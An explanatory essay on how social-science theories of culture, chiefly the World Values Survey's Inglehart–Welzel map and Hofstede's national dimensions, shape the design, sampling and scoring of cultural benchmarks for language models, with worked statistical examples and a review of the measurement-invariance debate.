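# How theories of cultural variation shape what AI evaluations cover

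## How does a theory of culture enter an AI evaluation?

A framework of cultural variation is a theory that identifies the dimensions along which human groups differ in culture and places actual groups on them. Social scientists built the best-known frameworks to compare countries. AI researchers have since borrowed them to test whether a language model that works well for people in one part of the world also works well for people elsewhere. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which lets them compare several models on the same test.

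AI evaluations test across cultures because the right answer to a question can depend on culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot what food to expect at a football game. In the United States a good answer is hot dogs and nachos, and in Japan it is gyoza and yakisoba. In a more serious hypothetical example from *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a health chatbot recommends a nursing home for an elderly parent to a Chinese user, which conflicts with the duty of care that traditional Chinese society places on children. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers, and almost all the studies had concluded that models favour Western culture and English or perform better on them.

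The nursing-home example already relies on a simple theory of culture. It treats Chinese users as one group with a shared value, although plenty of Chinese families use nursing homes. Some simplification is hard to avoid because nobody can measure culture directly. The word also has no settled meaning. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) points out that linguists use it for cues in communication, psychologists for mental processes between people, and anthropologists for shared patterns of behaviour. Each person also belongs to several cultures at once, by region, religion, profession and class.

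Researchers use something easier to record than culture as a proxy for it. Adilazuarda and colleagues distinguish demographic proxies, which identify a group of people (by nationality, language or age group), from semantic proxies, which identify a part of their lives (food, etiquette or values). A benchmark about festivals in Indonesia uses Indonesia as the demographic proxy and festivals as the semantic proxy.

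### Four choices in one small benchmark

Suppose a company sells an assistant that helps people plan weddings. Its researchers set out to write 200 questions to test whether the assistant's advice suits users from different cultures.

The people who build an evaluation have to decide what counts as one culture. If they choose the country, a Tamil Christian wedding and a Punjabi Sikh wedding both count towards a single score for India, and a decent average can hide terrible advice about Tamil weddings. If they choose language, India splits into many entries, while Spain, Mexico and Argentina merge into one. If they choose religion, Muslims in Indonesia and Morocco are grouped together, and India is divided along different lines. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues chose the country because, they say, it is the norm in the field. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through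 an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) mark six of the benchmarks they examined as treating the nation as the culture. One of the six, LLM-GLOBE, also uses the Arabic language to represent "Middle Eastern culture".

If the wedding team samples countries, it needs a list to draw from, called the sampling frame. The team can't select a country that is missing from the list, however many people live there. It might use the countries where the company has customers, or those in an international survey. It might also group the countries first and draw one from each group. If one group is "Confucian" and the team draws South Korea, South Korea represents China and Japan as well.

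A team that never considers theories of culture still ends up with a frame for what its evaluation covers. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One rater who favored founding dates in Colombia accounts for 2.70 percent of the items, or about 117 questions. A tally by region would therefore overstate how well the set covers the Global South. The same audit looked at 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of different models. There the frame depends on who uses the site. English prompts made up 76.3 percent of the conversations, while English has an estimated 25.9 percent share among the world's internet users.

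The wedding team then chooses its questions. It could ask about facts, such as what guests wear in Lagos, or about values, such as whether a couple should marry against their parents' wishes. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe four ways in which benchmarks frame culture: as knowledge to recall, as preferences that a group shares, as something people perform in a particular situation, or as a source of bias and stereotype. In their reading, most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference. Of the 55 papers in the 2024 review that used a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with the domain of emotions and values. Adilazuarda and colleagues suspect that one reason for this focus is the convenience of ready-made value questionnaires.

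A theory can also largely determine an evaluation's questions. *CultureScope* starts from the "iceberg" theory of culture, in which visible customs rest on a larger body of hidden assumptions. Zhang and colleagues divided culture into three layers and 140 narrow dimensions based on this theory. They searched the web for each dimension paired with the name of a culture (festival celebrations in Spanish culture, for instance), then had a language model write questions from the material they gathered. BLEnD, a well-known benchmark of everyday knowledge, uses six categories. The same model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

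The last choice is the standard for scoring, and it may be the easiest to overlook. Suppose 60 percent of people in a country say a couple needs their parents' approval to marry, and 40 percent disagree. If the evaluation treats the majority view as the correct answer, a model that always replies "needed" gets full marks. If it compares the model's replies with the spread of opinion, that same model is off by 40 percentage points, and a model that replies "needed" 60 percent of the time gets full marks.

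Researchers have used both kinds of standard, and others. AlKhamissi and colleagues list six benchmarks that take majority votes as the truth, and object that this method discards disagreement as noise when it is a normal part of cultural life. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) estimates a consensus answer from the human responses in each country and checks whether a group of models arrives at the same one. *JuICE* (2026) describes a project in which a jury of language models reads free-text answers and scores them on the value scales of GLOBE, a cross-national study of managers. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues instead drew on an existing global survey that asked people what they consider most important in their own culture. They sorted the replies from nine countries under eleven headings, such as cuisine and customs, and compared each heading's weight in a country's replies with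 its weight in the models' descriptions of that country. This standard has the advantage of coming from the people concerned, but the eleven headings came from an existing taxonomy, and another model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) did the sorting.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey answers as a standard altogether. It argues, among other things, that a model that matches one country's answers can't match another's, and so could handle at most one culture. This seems right when the prompt names no country, but the objection is much weaker when it does, because the same model can then give different answers for different countries.

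### Three families of framework

Three families of framework can fill in some or all of these choices ready-made.

Value maps divide the world by how people answer surveys. The best known, the Inglehart–Welzel map, places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. It then groups the countries into labelled cultural zones, such as "Confucian" or "African-Islamic". A benchmark team can take countries and groups from the map, and questions from the surveys behind it.

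National culture dimensions give each country a score on several scales. Geert Hofstede's framework has six: power distance (how far people accept hierarchy), individualism, motivation towards achievement, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. GLOBE, which surveyed middle managers in 62 societies, has nine. Hofstede meant such scales only for whole groups, as *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, so the unit of analysis is the country. Researchers can write the scores into a model's instructions. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) turned them into phrases like "highly hierarchical", added similar phrases from the Inglehart–Welzel map, and used both sets to steer models role-playing people from a given culture.

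Civilization typologies divide the world into a few large blocs, mainly by religion and long shared history. Samuel Huntington's is the most famous. They include no questionnaire or scale, so evaluation designers can use them to choose which groups to sample but must get the questions and scoring method elsewhere.

Researchers often have several frameworks to choose from and pick the one that suits their topic. Harrington et al. (2026), in *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, compared how students in different countries judge the use of generative AI in coursework. They considered Hofstede, GLOBE, the World Values Survey and the theories of Shalom Schwartz and Fons Trompenaars. They chose Hofstede, partly because they thought the Schwartz and World Values Survey frameworks fitted a classroom less well. A team with a different topic could just as reasonably choose another framework and end up comparing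 different things.

### The World Values Survey

Much of the human data behind these evaluations comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), a network of social scientists who have run national surveys since 1981 on religion, gender roles, work, democracy, tolerance, the environment and well-being. According to the WVS's *Values Change the World*, a local organisation in each country interviews members of the public face to face, supervised by academic researchers. Interviewers in every country use the same core questionnaire, translated into the local language. The network wants samples that represent the country by age, sex, occupation and region. It aims for random sampling "where possible", so some samples may not be random.

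By 2007 the network had surveyed 97 societies, home to 88 percent of the world's population. That total combines five waves, of which the first covered 20 countries, the fourth 67 and the fifth 54, so a benchmark that uses a single wave draws on far fewer societies. The fifth wave had about 77,000 respondents, or roughly 1,400 per country. The network would like to include every country, but each one needs its own lead investigator and full documentation before its data can enter a wave. A country where nobody can run the survey is therefore missing from any sampling frame that an AI team builds from the survey.

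The WVS grew out of the European Values Surveys, and researchers merge its data with those of the European Values Study to form the Integrated Values Survey (IVS). AI researchers can then compare a model's answers to IVS questions with people's answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), for example, examines how consistently models answer IVS questions before anyone places those models on a value map.

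The World Values Survey appeals to AI teams because its data are free, its questions have fixed answer options, and thousands of people have already answered them. A typical prompt in the 2024 review asks whether people in a named country think that claiming government benefits without a right to them is never justifiable, always justifiable, or something in between. In a 2024 study, Badr AlKhamissi and three co-authors compared models' answers to 30 questions from the survey's seventh wave with those of its respondents. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes WorldValuesBench as using the same wave but having the model predict a person's answers from demographic details.

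### What reviews of the field find

Benchmark papers seldom define culture. None of the 90 papers Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed defined it explicitly, beyond the occasional phrase about a group's way of life. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies from 2023 to early 2025, most of them about image generators, and found that many gave no definition and some gave a very general one. The wedding team can't work out whom to test or what to ask from a phrase like "way of life", so in practice the proxy serves as the definition.

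Kiden and colleagues sort the proxies into demographic ones, such as nationality or gender; material ones, such as food, clothing or landmarks; and non-material ones, such as festivals, religion or values. Demographic proxies were the most common, and only a few studies combined all three kinds.

The reviews differ on which demographic proxy is most common. In the 2024 review, 37 papers used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) found nationality in 36 percent of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) found that the main proxy was language in 72.8 percent of 378 papers, geography in 22.2 percent and something else in 5 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from which papers each team counted. *CultureMINE* draws heavily on the main archive of language-technology research and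 includes work on translation and dialect, where language is the natural unit, whereas the 2024 review covered only studies of large language models. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a survey of 105 cultural-alignment benchmarks that relied heavily on national categories, so country may well be the most common proxy in tests of values, even if language is the most common across the field.

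Many authors know that their proxies are weak. In about 37 percent of the papers that Zhou and colleagues read, the authors questioned their own choice of proxy, and in 40 percent they admitted that they covered only a few cultures. Zhou and colleagues blame a lack of theory, but the percentages can't confirm this because they measure only what authors admitted. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the use of proxies "wholly sensible", since no practical single definition exists, and ask mainly that authors say which proxies they used. That would take almost no effort, and a reader of the wedding benchmark would find a sentence explaining each of the four choices very useful.

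AI evaluations rarely draw on social-science theories. Chakraborty and colleagues examined how researchers built the datasets in 320 papers and found that theories and value surveys were among the least common inputs, far behind native speakers, existing cultural sources, web data and machine-generated text. Zhang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival benchmark, mark five earlier benchmarks as having no theoretical guidance, including WorldValuesBench. WorldValuesBench may add no theory of its own, but all its questions come from the World Values Survey, whose designers had already decided which values were worth asking about.

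## How well do two dimensions describe the world's values?

The Inglehart–Welzel map reduces a questionnaire of about 250 questions to two numbers per country. Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, worked out the two dimensions in the 1990s, and he and Christian Welzel published an influential version of the map in 2005. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), a note announcing a new edition, claims that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions, despite many smaller differences.

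Country averages on a handful of survey questions vary mainly along two dimensions, and researchers with quite different data keep finding something similar. It is much less clear that the two dimensions measure the same thing in every country, or that the axes have to be oriented the way Inglehart and Welzel chose.

### The ten questions

According to Allison, Wang and Kaminsky (2021), in *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, Inglehart started with only the survey's questions about modernist and postmodernist values, and found the two dimensions in its second wave. He then repeated the analysis on the 23 variables shared by the first two waves to confirm the result. Since 2000, he and his co-authors have used only ten variables. The table shortens the wording in *Inglehart's values*, a list from the Swedish research institute IFFS. The country averages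 come from *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti, 2020), which rebuilt the map for 54 countries from the survey's sixth wave (2010–2014).

| Question | Axis | Lowest and highest country average |
|---|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? (1 not at all, 10 very) | Traditional to secular-rational | 3.48 China, 9.87 Yemen |
| Can abortion be justified? (1 never, 10 always) | Traditional to secular-rational | 1.52 Pakistan, 8.00 Sweden |
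| How proud are you of your nationality? (1 very, 4 not at all) | Traditional to secular-rational | 1.06 Ghana, 2.18 Taiwan |
| Would more respect for authority be good? (1 good, 3 bad) | Traditional to secular-rational | 1.06 Ghana, 2.73 Japan |
| Should children learn obedience and faith, or independence and determination? (1 to 5) | Traditional to secular-rational | 2.07 Yemen, 4.26 Japan |
| How happy are you? (1 very, 4 not at all) | Survival to self-expression | 1.39 Mexico, 2.26 Iraq |
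| Have you signed a petition? (1 yes, 3 would never) | Survival to self-expression | 1.19 New Zealand, 2.86 Azerbaijan |
| Can homosexuality be justified? (1 never, 10 always) | Survival to self-expression | 1.13 Armenia, 8.47 Sweden |
| Can you trust most people? (1 yes, 2 need to be careful) | Survival to self-expression | 1.33 Netherlands, 1.97 Philippines |
| Do you put order and stable prices first, or free speech and a say in government? (1 to 3) | Survival to self-expression | 1.28 Tunisia, 2.24 Sweden |

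Some of these gaps are very large. The Dutch average of 1.33 on the trust question means that about 67 percent of respondents thought most people could be trusted, compared with about 3 percent in the Philippines.

On the questionnaire's happiness question, 1 means "very happy", which makes Mexico the happiest of the 54 countries and Iraq the unhappiest. De Benedictis and colleagues describe the scale as running from unhappy to happy, which would reverse the two. The mistake doesn't affect their map, because reversing a scale only changes a sign in the calculation.

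The names of the axes are fairly loose interpretations. For example, the World Values Survey describes the self-expression axis as showing how far people can plan their lives free of obligations to family, but none of the axis's five questions mentions family.

### From answers to coordinates

To build the map, researchers first average the answers to each question in each country. De Benedictis and colleagues ended up with a table of 54 rows and ten columns, and the later steps use only these averages. Countries can also drop out at this stage. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* kept only the 88 countries with complete data on all ten questions, while an earlier study of language models reported 107.

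The ten columns use different scales, so researchers standardize them next. For each question, they subtract the average across all countries and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries spread. The average for the importance of God is 7.78. If the standard deviation were 2, China's 3.48 would become a score of about −2.1, meaning that many standard deviations below average. Standardizing keeps a ten-point question from counting more than a two-point one.

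Then comes principal component analysis, a method for summarizing many columns of numbers with a few. Imagine a survey with only two questions, abortion and homosexuality. Plot each country as a dot, with one standardized score along the bottom and the other up the side. Countries that are high on one question tend to be high on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud that runs diagonally. The analysis draws a line through the cloud in the direction in which the dots spread out most. This line is the first component, and a country's score on it is its position along the line:

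PC1 = (abortion + homosexuality) / √2

The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation. Here it is the difference between the two answers, divided by √2. Each standardized question has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the total variance is 2. If the correlation between the questions is 0.8, the first component has a variance of 1.8 and the second 0.2. The first therefore "explains" 90 percent of the variance, and replacing each country's two numbers with one loses only a tenth of the information, as measured by variance.

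With ten questions the cloud has ten dimensions, too many to draw, but the procedure is the same. Each component is a weighted sum of the ten standardized scores. The computer picks the weights that maximize the first component's variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It then does the same for the second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first.

Inglehart and Welzel also rotate the two components using varimax, which turns the axes until each question belongs as clearly as possible to one of them. The rotation affects which questions group together. In the first component that De Benedictis and colleagues report, questions about God, abortion, national pride and independence in children (all from the traditional axis) are grouped with questions about homosexuality, trust and petitions (from the other axis).

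Finally, researchers convert the scores to the map's published coordinates. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* uses these formulas:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country with component scores of 1 and −1 lands at (2.19, −1.62). The conversion keeps the order of countries on each axis but stretches the map about 12 percent more horizontally than vertically. Two countries that differ in self-expression therefore appear slightly further apart than two that differ equally in secular values.

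### What the 70 percent is a share of

People who describe the map often say that its two dimensions explain about 70 percent of the variation between cultures. De Benedictis and colleagues got 71 percent. They used ten standardized questions, which have a total variance of 10, and the first two components accounted for 7.1 of it. The 71 percent is therefore a share of the variation between 54 countries' averages on ten chosen questions. It leaves out the other 248 questions in that survey wave and all variation within countries.

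The percentage is still impressive, since two components would explain only 20 percent, or somewhat more by chance, if the ten questions were unrelated. But Inglehart chose questions that suited his theory, which partly explains why the percentage is so high.

Allison and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of selection. They kept 198 questions from the same wave, covering 56 countries and 85,264 people, and used a model based on the spread of answers in each country instead of the average. They found five dimensions: religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism and societal tranquility. They also write that attempts to replicate the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions have failed. There is some support for this, since Rudnev (2011), a values researcher, could not reproduce Inglehart's factors from the fifth wave alone.

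That is too strong as a general statement, though. De Benedictis and colleagues recovered two strong components from the sixth wave. *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* (2022) reports a successful replication with data from 2017 to 2022, even after allowing for criticisms of Inglehart's choice of questions. Researchers usually find two dimensions when they repeat Inglehart's procedure on country averages, but they may well need more if they start from the whole questionnaire.

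Countries with the same average answers can still differ in how those answers are related. De Benedictis and colleagues imagine two countries in which half the people believe in God and half trust others. In one country the believers are the people who trust others, and in the other they are the people who don't. Both countries would sit on the same spot on the map, although religion plays a very different part in their social lives. The researchers measured this kind of difference between real countries by comparing how the ten answers relate to one another in each. The result had a correlation of −0.03 with distance on the original map, so that distance is practically useless for predicting how much two countries differ in this way.

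### Does a score mean the same thing everywhere?

A map of averages assumes that the questions work the same way in each country, a condition statisticians call measurement invariance. Sokolov (2018) explains in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that if this condition fails, a difference in scores may reflect how people understand or answer the questions instead of their values.

The usual test treats an attitude as something hidden that influences a person's answers:

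answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer the model predicts for a person whose attitude is zero. The error is whatever else affected the answer.

Researchers test for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- Configural invariance requires the same structure. The same questions have to reflect the same attitude in every country.
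- Metric invariance also requires the same loadings, so that one more unit of the attitude raises the answer equally everywhere.
- Scalar invariance also requires the same intercepts. Only then can researchers safely compare averages, and comparing averages is the whole purpose of the map.

Suppose people in countries A and B rate divorce from 1 to 10, and they are equally tolerant of it, with an attitude of 4 on the hidden scale. In country A the intercept is 1 and the loading is 1, so the average answer is 1 + 4 = 5. In country B the loading is the same but the intercept is 2, perhaps because people there think it rude to condemn others outright, so the average answer is 6. Scalar invariance fails, and B looks more tolerant than A although it isn't.

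Now suppose B has an intercept of 1 but a loading of 0.5. Its average is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so it looks less tolerant than A. If the attitude in both countries rises to 8, A scores 9 and B scores 5. The false gap grows from 2 points to 4, so adding a fixed number of points to B's score would not correct the comparison.

### The dispute over comparability

In 2016 the political scientists Alemán and Woods tested both axes of the map, along with two newer indices from Welzel, on survey data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the measures were mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few rich Western democracies. However, Sokolov points out that they tested a modified version of Welzel's emancipative values index and covered only four of his ten cultural zones, three of which were represented by a single country each.

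Sokolov then tested that index across all ten zones. It measures emancipative values, Welzel's successor to self-expression values, with twelve questions in four groups: autonomy, choice, equality and voice. The index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one question had a loading below 0.30, the usual minimum, and some loadings were negative. Sokolov had to remove the question about protecting freedom of speech in five zones to get the model to run.

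Only the "choice" group (divorce, abortion and homosexuality) passed, and only on a more lenient test that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts. Even then, nine Muslim-majority countries and territories fitted badly in at least one wave. In most of them, acceptance of homosexuality had an unusually weak link to acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov suggests this is because Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances. He regards the weak link as a real cultural difference more than a flaw in the survey. When he corrected the country averages for the differences he had found, they correlated with the raw averages at 0.905 to 0.935 in three waves and 0.817 in a fourth. The rankings were similar, but some countries changed places.

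Sokolov's test doesn't settle the matter for the map, which uses a different mix of questions. But it raises a possible problem, because the one group of questions that passed included both abortion and homosexuality, which the map puts on separate axes.

Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, rejected the test itself. They argued that a measure of culture should be judged by its links to other things, such as democracy, and that patterns among country averages are real even when they are absent among individuals. Individual answers contain a lot of random error, for example when a respondent is tired or misreads a question, but such errors largely cancel out when averaged over a thousand or more interviews.

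Welzel went further in a reply that Rudnev published on his blog (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016). Two countries can reach the same total score through very different combinations of answers. Welzel says that if the totals have the same consequences, the combinations are interchangeable and the measure is equivalent in the sense that matters. He calls this "compositional substitutability".

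In 2021 Welzel and colleagues added the argument that when nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest possible answer, there is little variation left to correlate with anything. Armenia, for example, averaged 1.13 on the question about homosexuality. Since no answer can be below 1, at least 87 percent of respondents must have chosen "never justified". The question would then correlate only weakly with the others even if Armenians understood it exactly as Swedes do.

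Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) objected in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel and colleagues had not given enough theoretical reason to exempt their index from the usual tests. They also said that statisticians have methods for handling answers that bunch at the end of a scale. Finally, they argued that checking a measure against outside variables can't replace a test of comparability, because the check already assumes that the measure's scores are comparable.

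### Which arguments survive

Much of the dispute is about what kind of measure the index is. In a reflective measure, such as an algebra test, a hidden trait causes the answers. A pupil who is good at algebra tends to get all the questions right, so the answers should correlate, and low correlations are a warning sign. In a formative measure, such as a price index, the items define what is being measured. A price index includes both rent and bread, but nobody expects their prices to rise together, so low correlations are not a problem.

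Welzel and Inglehart say their indices are formative, and some survey measures clearly are. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* accepts this defence for a scale of authoritarian beliefs about democracy, such as the belief that military rule can be an essential part of it. The scale fails configural invariance, but the article argues that the scale's links to outside variables are the better test.

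For the map the defence is harder to sustain. A price index takes its weights from what people spend. The map takes its weights from correlations between the questions, so it relies on the same kind of pattern that a formative measure is supposed to do without. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, makes a similar complaint about Welzel's use of factor analysis. Welzel and Inglehart can reply that they need the correlations only between countries, where they are strong, and I think this is their best answer. (It also fits the way they build the map, from averages.)

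 By that route, though, they run into a different problem.

Averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. In the divorce example, everyone in country B added a point out of politeness, so an average over a million such people would still be a point too high. If the same habit affects several questions, it can even create correlations between their country averages. In a simulation, Sokolov found that such shared bias can make these correlations look stronger than they are. Strong correlations between country averages therefore don't prove that the averages are sound.

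Another weakness of links to outside variables is that a researcher who looks for questions that correlate with national income will certainly find some, as Rudnev notes, so the correlation is weak evidence of what the questions measure. He also asks how a belief in teaching children independence could make up for intolerance of homosexuality. A middling score might mean strong support for teaching independence, strong tolerance of homosexuality, or a moderate amount of both.

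The arithmetic argument from 2021 is right about cases like Armenia, but it can't explain all the failures. Sokolov had already used a method designed for ordered categories on nine of his twelve questions, and they still failed.

The averages can still be useful. Bart Meuleman and Daniel Oberski, who both signed the 2022 reply, had each argued earlier that a failed invariance test often does not lead to wrong conclusions in practice. Differences in how people answer surveys could not plausibly explain the gap between Armenia's 1.13 and Sweden's 8.47 on homosexuality. Large differences between countries on single questions are probably real, but a small gap between two countries on a whole axis is much weaker evidence of a real difference. The tests also give little support to the idea that self-expression is one attitude that people everywhere hold to different degrees.

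### Turning the axes

Researchers have proposed so many dimensions of culture that the lists look incompatible. In *Two-Dimensional Models of Cultural Differences*, Fog (2023) looked for a common pattern in 92 cultural variables from 33 published studies that together covered 125 countries. Two factors accounted for 49 percent of the variance. The first, with 34 percent, runs from poor and war-torn countries to the welfare states of northern Europe. The second, with 15 percent, runs from East Asia to Latin America. Three more factors accounted for another 23 percent, but Fog could see no clear pattern in them.

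The 49 percent is a share of something much broader than the map's 71 percent is, so it isn't a worse result. But the 33 studies are not fully independent. For example, Hofstede's framework gained two dimensions in 2010 that drew heavily on the World Values Survey, so some of the agreement comes from shared data.

Fog's two factors describe much the same arrangement of countries as the Inglehart–Welzel map, but with the axes rotated. Both factors run diagonally across that map. The first runs from the African and Islamic countries at the lower left to northern Europe at the upper right, and the second from the Confucian countries at the top to Latin America at the bottom.

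A small example shows what turning the axes does. Put country P at (1, 0.2) and country Q at (1, −0.2). P is in the upper right quarter of the map and Q in the lower right, so one counts as secular and the other as traditional. Now turn the axes 45 degrees clockwise. The new coordinates are:

x′ = (x − y) / √2

y′ = (x + y) / √2

P moves to (0.57, 0.85) and Q to (0.85, 0.57). Both are now in the upper right quarter. The distance between them after the turn is still 0.4.

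A third country, R, is at (0.2, 1). On the original axes it is in the same quarter as P, although it is 1.13 from P, nearly three times as far as Q is. After the rotation, R is at (−0.57, 0.85), in a different quarter from both. If a benchmark team picked one country from each quarter, the rotation would therefore change the groups it chose from. Picking countries that are far apart would avoid this problem, because rotation doesn't change the distances between them.

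According to *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?*, no rotation of the axes is right or wrong. Fog prefers to leave the factors unrotated, so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, and warns that under varimax a small change in the variables can produce a radically different solution. The two positions are compatible. Fog's choice is useful for studying why so many cultural variables go together, but the mathematics allows any rotation, so "secular-rational" and "self-expression" are two convenient directions among many.

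### Does the map rank societies?

Critics have long objected that the map arranges countries by how modern they are and presents the result as a description of culture. They can point to the theory behind the map, which is that societies develop from agrarian to industrial to knowledge economies and that their values change along the way. The World Values Survey describes countries as moving from the lower left of the map to the upper right as they grow richer and better educated, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression", which implies that the countries at the lower left are morally behind.

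Rudnev connects the objection to the dispute over measurement. When answers to the index's questions don't correlate in a country such as Uganda, Welzel and Inglehart can conclude that Ugandans have not yet formed the value clearly, so they never have to fault the index. Rudnev finds this arrogant and compares it to making nations sit an exam in emancipative values.

Welzel called the charge absurd. He replied in Rudnev's post that, by the same reasoning, science would have to ban all normative theory and medicine could no longer define health. This is a fair defence of having a standard, but he thereby concedes that the index contains one, and doctors don't present a scale from sick to healthy as a neutral map of human variety.

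Modernization theorists can give a better answer by pointing to their evidence. They predict that values shift as people become more prosperous and live longer, which data could refute. Fog's first factor correlates strongly (0.74) with the human development index, which measures income, education and life expectancy. The theory also predicts that countries with different pasts will keep different values even as they grow richer. Fog's second factor, which he explains partly by farming and colonial history, fits that prediction.

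A correlation with development doesn't show that one end of the scale is morally ahead. The direction of each axis in principal component analysis is arbitrary. Reversing both axes would move northern Europe to the lower left without changing any of the distances between countries. The idea of progress comes from the theory, and an AI team can use the distances on the map without accepting that idea.

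## What do Hofstede's national culture dimensions measure?

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries on four dimensions of national culture using surveys that IBM gave its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. He later added two more dimensions. The IBM surveys covered only one company's staff, whereas the surveys behind the Inglehart–Welzel map sample the general public.

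People who use Hofstede's framework either look up his published country scores or run his 24-question survey, the Values Survey Module (VSM 2013), and calculate new scores from the answers. The published scores for individualism agree fairly well with other measures of it, but the evidence for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance is weak. The VSM 2013 did badly in a test across 57 countries.

### From staff surveys to six dimensions

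IBM had not written its questionnaire to compare national values, so Hofstede had to pick out the useful questions afterwards. He had more than 100,000 completed questionnaires. He recalls in *The concept of culture* that he first looked for patterns among individual employees, and only "after a long struggle" discovered that the data made more sense when he compared country averages. IBM had surveyed staff in 72 countries, and his 1980 book, *Culture's Consequences*, covered the 40 with at least 50 respondents.

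The definitions below follow Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, and Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*.

| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept an unequal distribution of power | IBM surveys |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate family, and belong to a loose society instead of a tightly knit group | IBM surveys |
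| Masculinity | Society puts achievement, assertiveness and material success ahead of caring and cooperation | IBM surveys |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous and unpredictable situations make people uncomfortable | IBM surveys |
| Long-term orientation | People save, persevere and invest in education to prepare for the future | A 1987 survey by Asian researchers |
| Indulgence | Society lets people freely enjoy life and have fun | World Values Survey |

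The 1987 survey was meant to correct a possible Western bias in IBM's questions. It found no sign of uncertainty avoidance, but it did find a new dimension, which the researchers called Confucian dynamism and Hofstede renamed long-term orientation. In 2010, Hofstede added indulgence, which Michael Minkov had found in World Values Survey data, and used the same data to extend long-term orientation to more countries.

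The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes the official scores, now calls the masculinity dimension "motivation towards achievement and success" because the old name made some customers uncomfortable. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that the meaning and the country scores stayed the same.

### Calculating a score

The VSM 2013 has four questions for each dimension, all with answers from 1 to 5. The formulas for power distance (PDI) and individualism (IDV) are:

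PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

IDV = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C

Here m04 is a country's average answer to question 4, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses separately for each dimension.

The four individualism questions ask how important something would be in an ideal job: time for personal life (1), job security (4), interesting work (6) and a job that family and friends respect (9). Answers range from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"), so a high average means people care less. A country therefore scores as individualistic if its people care more about personal time than about security, and more about interesting work than about having a respected job.

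The power distance score rises when people care more about having a boss they can respect (2) than about being consulted by their boss (7). It also rises when they say that subordinates are often afraid to contradict their boss (20) and when they agree that nobody should have to work under two bosses (23).

Take two invented countries:

| | Personal time (m01) | Job security (m04) | Interesting work (m06) | Respected job (m09) |
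|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Country B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Leaving out the constant, their scores are:

A: 35(1.6 − 1.8) + 35(2.3 − 1.9) = −7 + 14 = 7

B: 35(2.0 − 1.6) + 35(2.7 − 1.7) = 14 + 35 = 49

The average answers differ by at most 0.4, but the scores are 42 points apart because the formula multiplies the differences by large weights. A change of 0.2 in the average answer to one question moves the score by 7 points.

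### The free constant

Without the constant C, an individualism score can range from −280 to 280. Researchers use C to move their scores into the range from 0 to 100 or, as *CulFiT* (2025) puts it, to "anchor new data to Hofstede's old dataset".

Suppose the published scores are 30 for country A and 60 for country B, and the new scores are 7 and 49 when the researcher sets C to 0. Setting C to 23 makes A match its published score but puts B 12 points too high, while setting it to 11 makes B match but leaves A 12 points too low. The researcher can therefore make either country match its published score, regardless of how people there answered. But no choice of C changes the gap between the countries in the new data, which is 42 points, compared with 30 in the published data.

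A survey of a single country can't confirm or contradict that country's published score. A researcher has to survey at least two countries, and can compare only the differences between their scores with the published differences.

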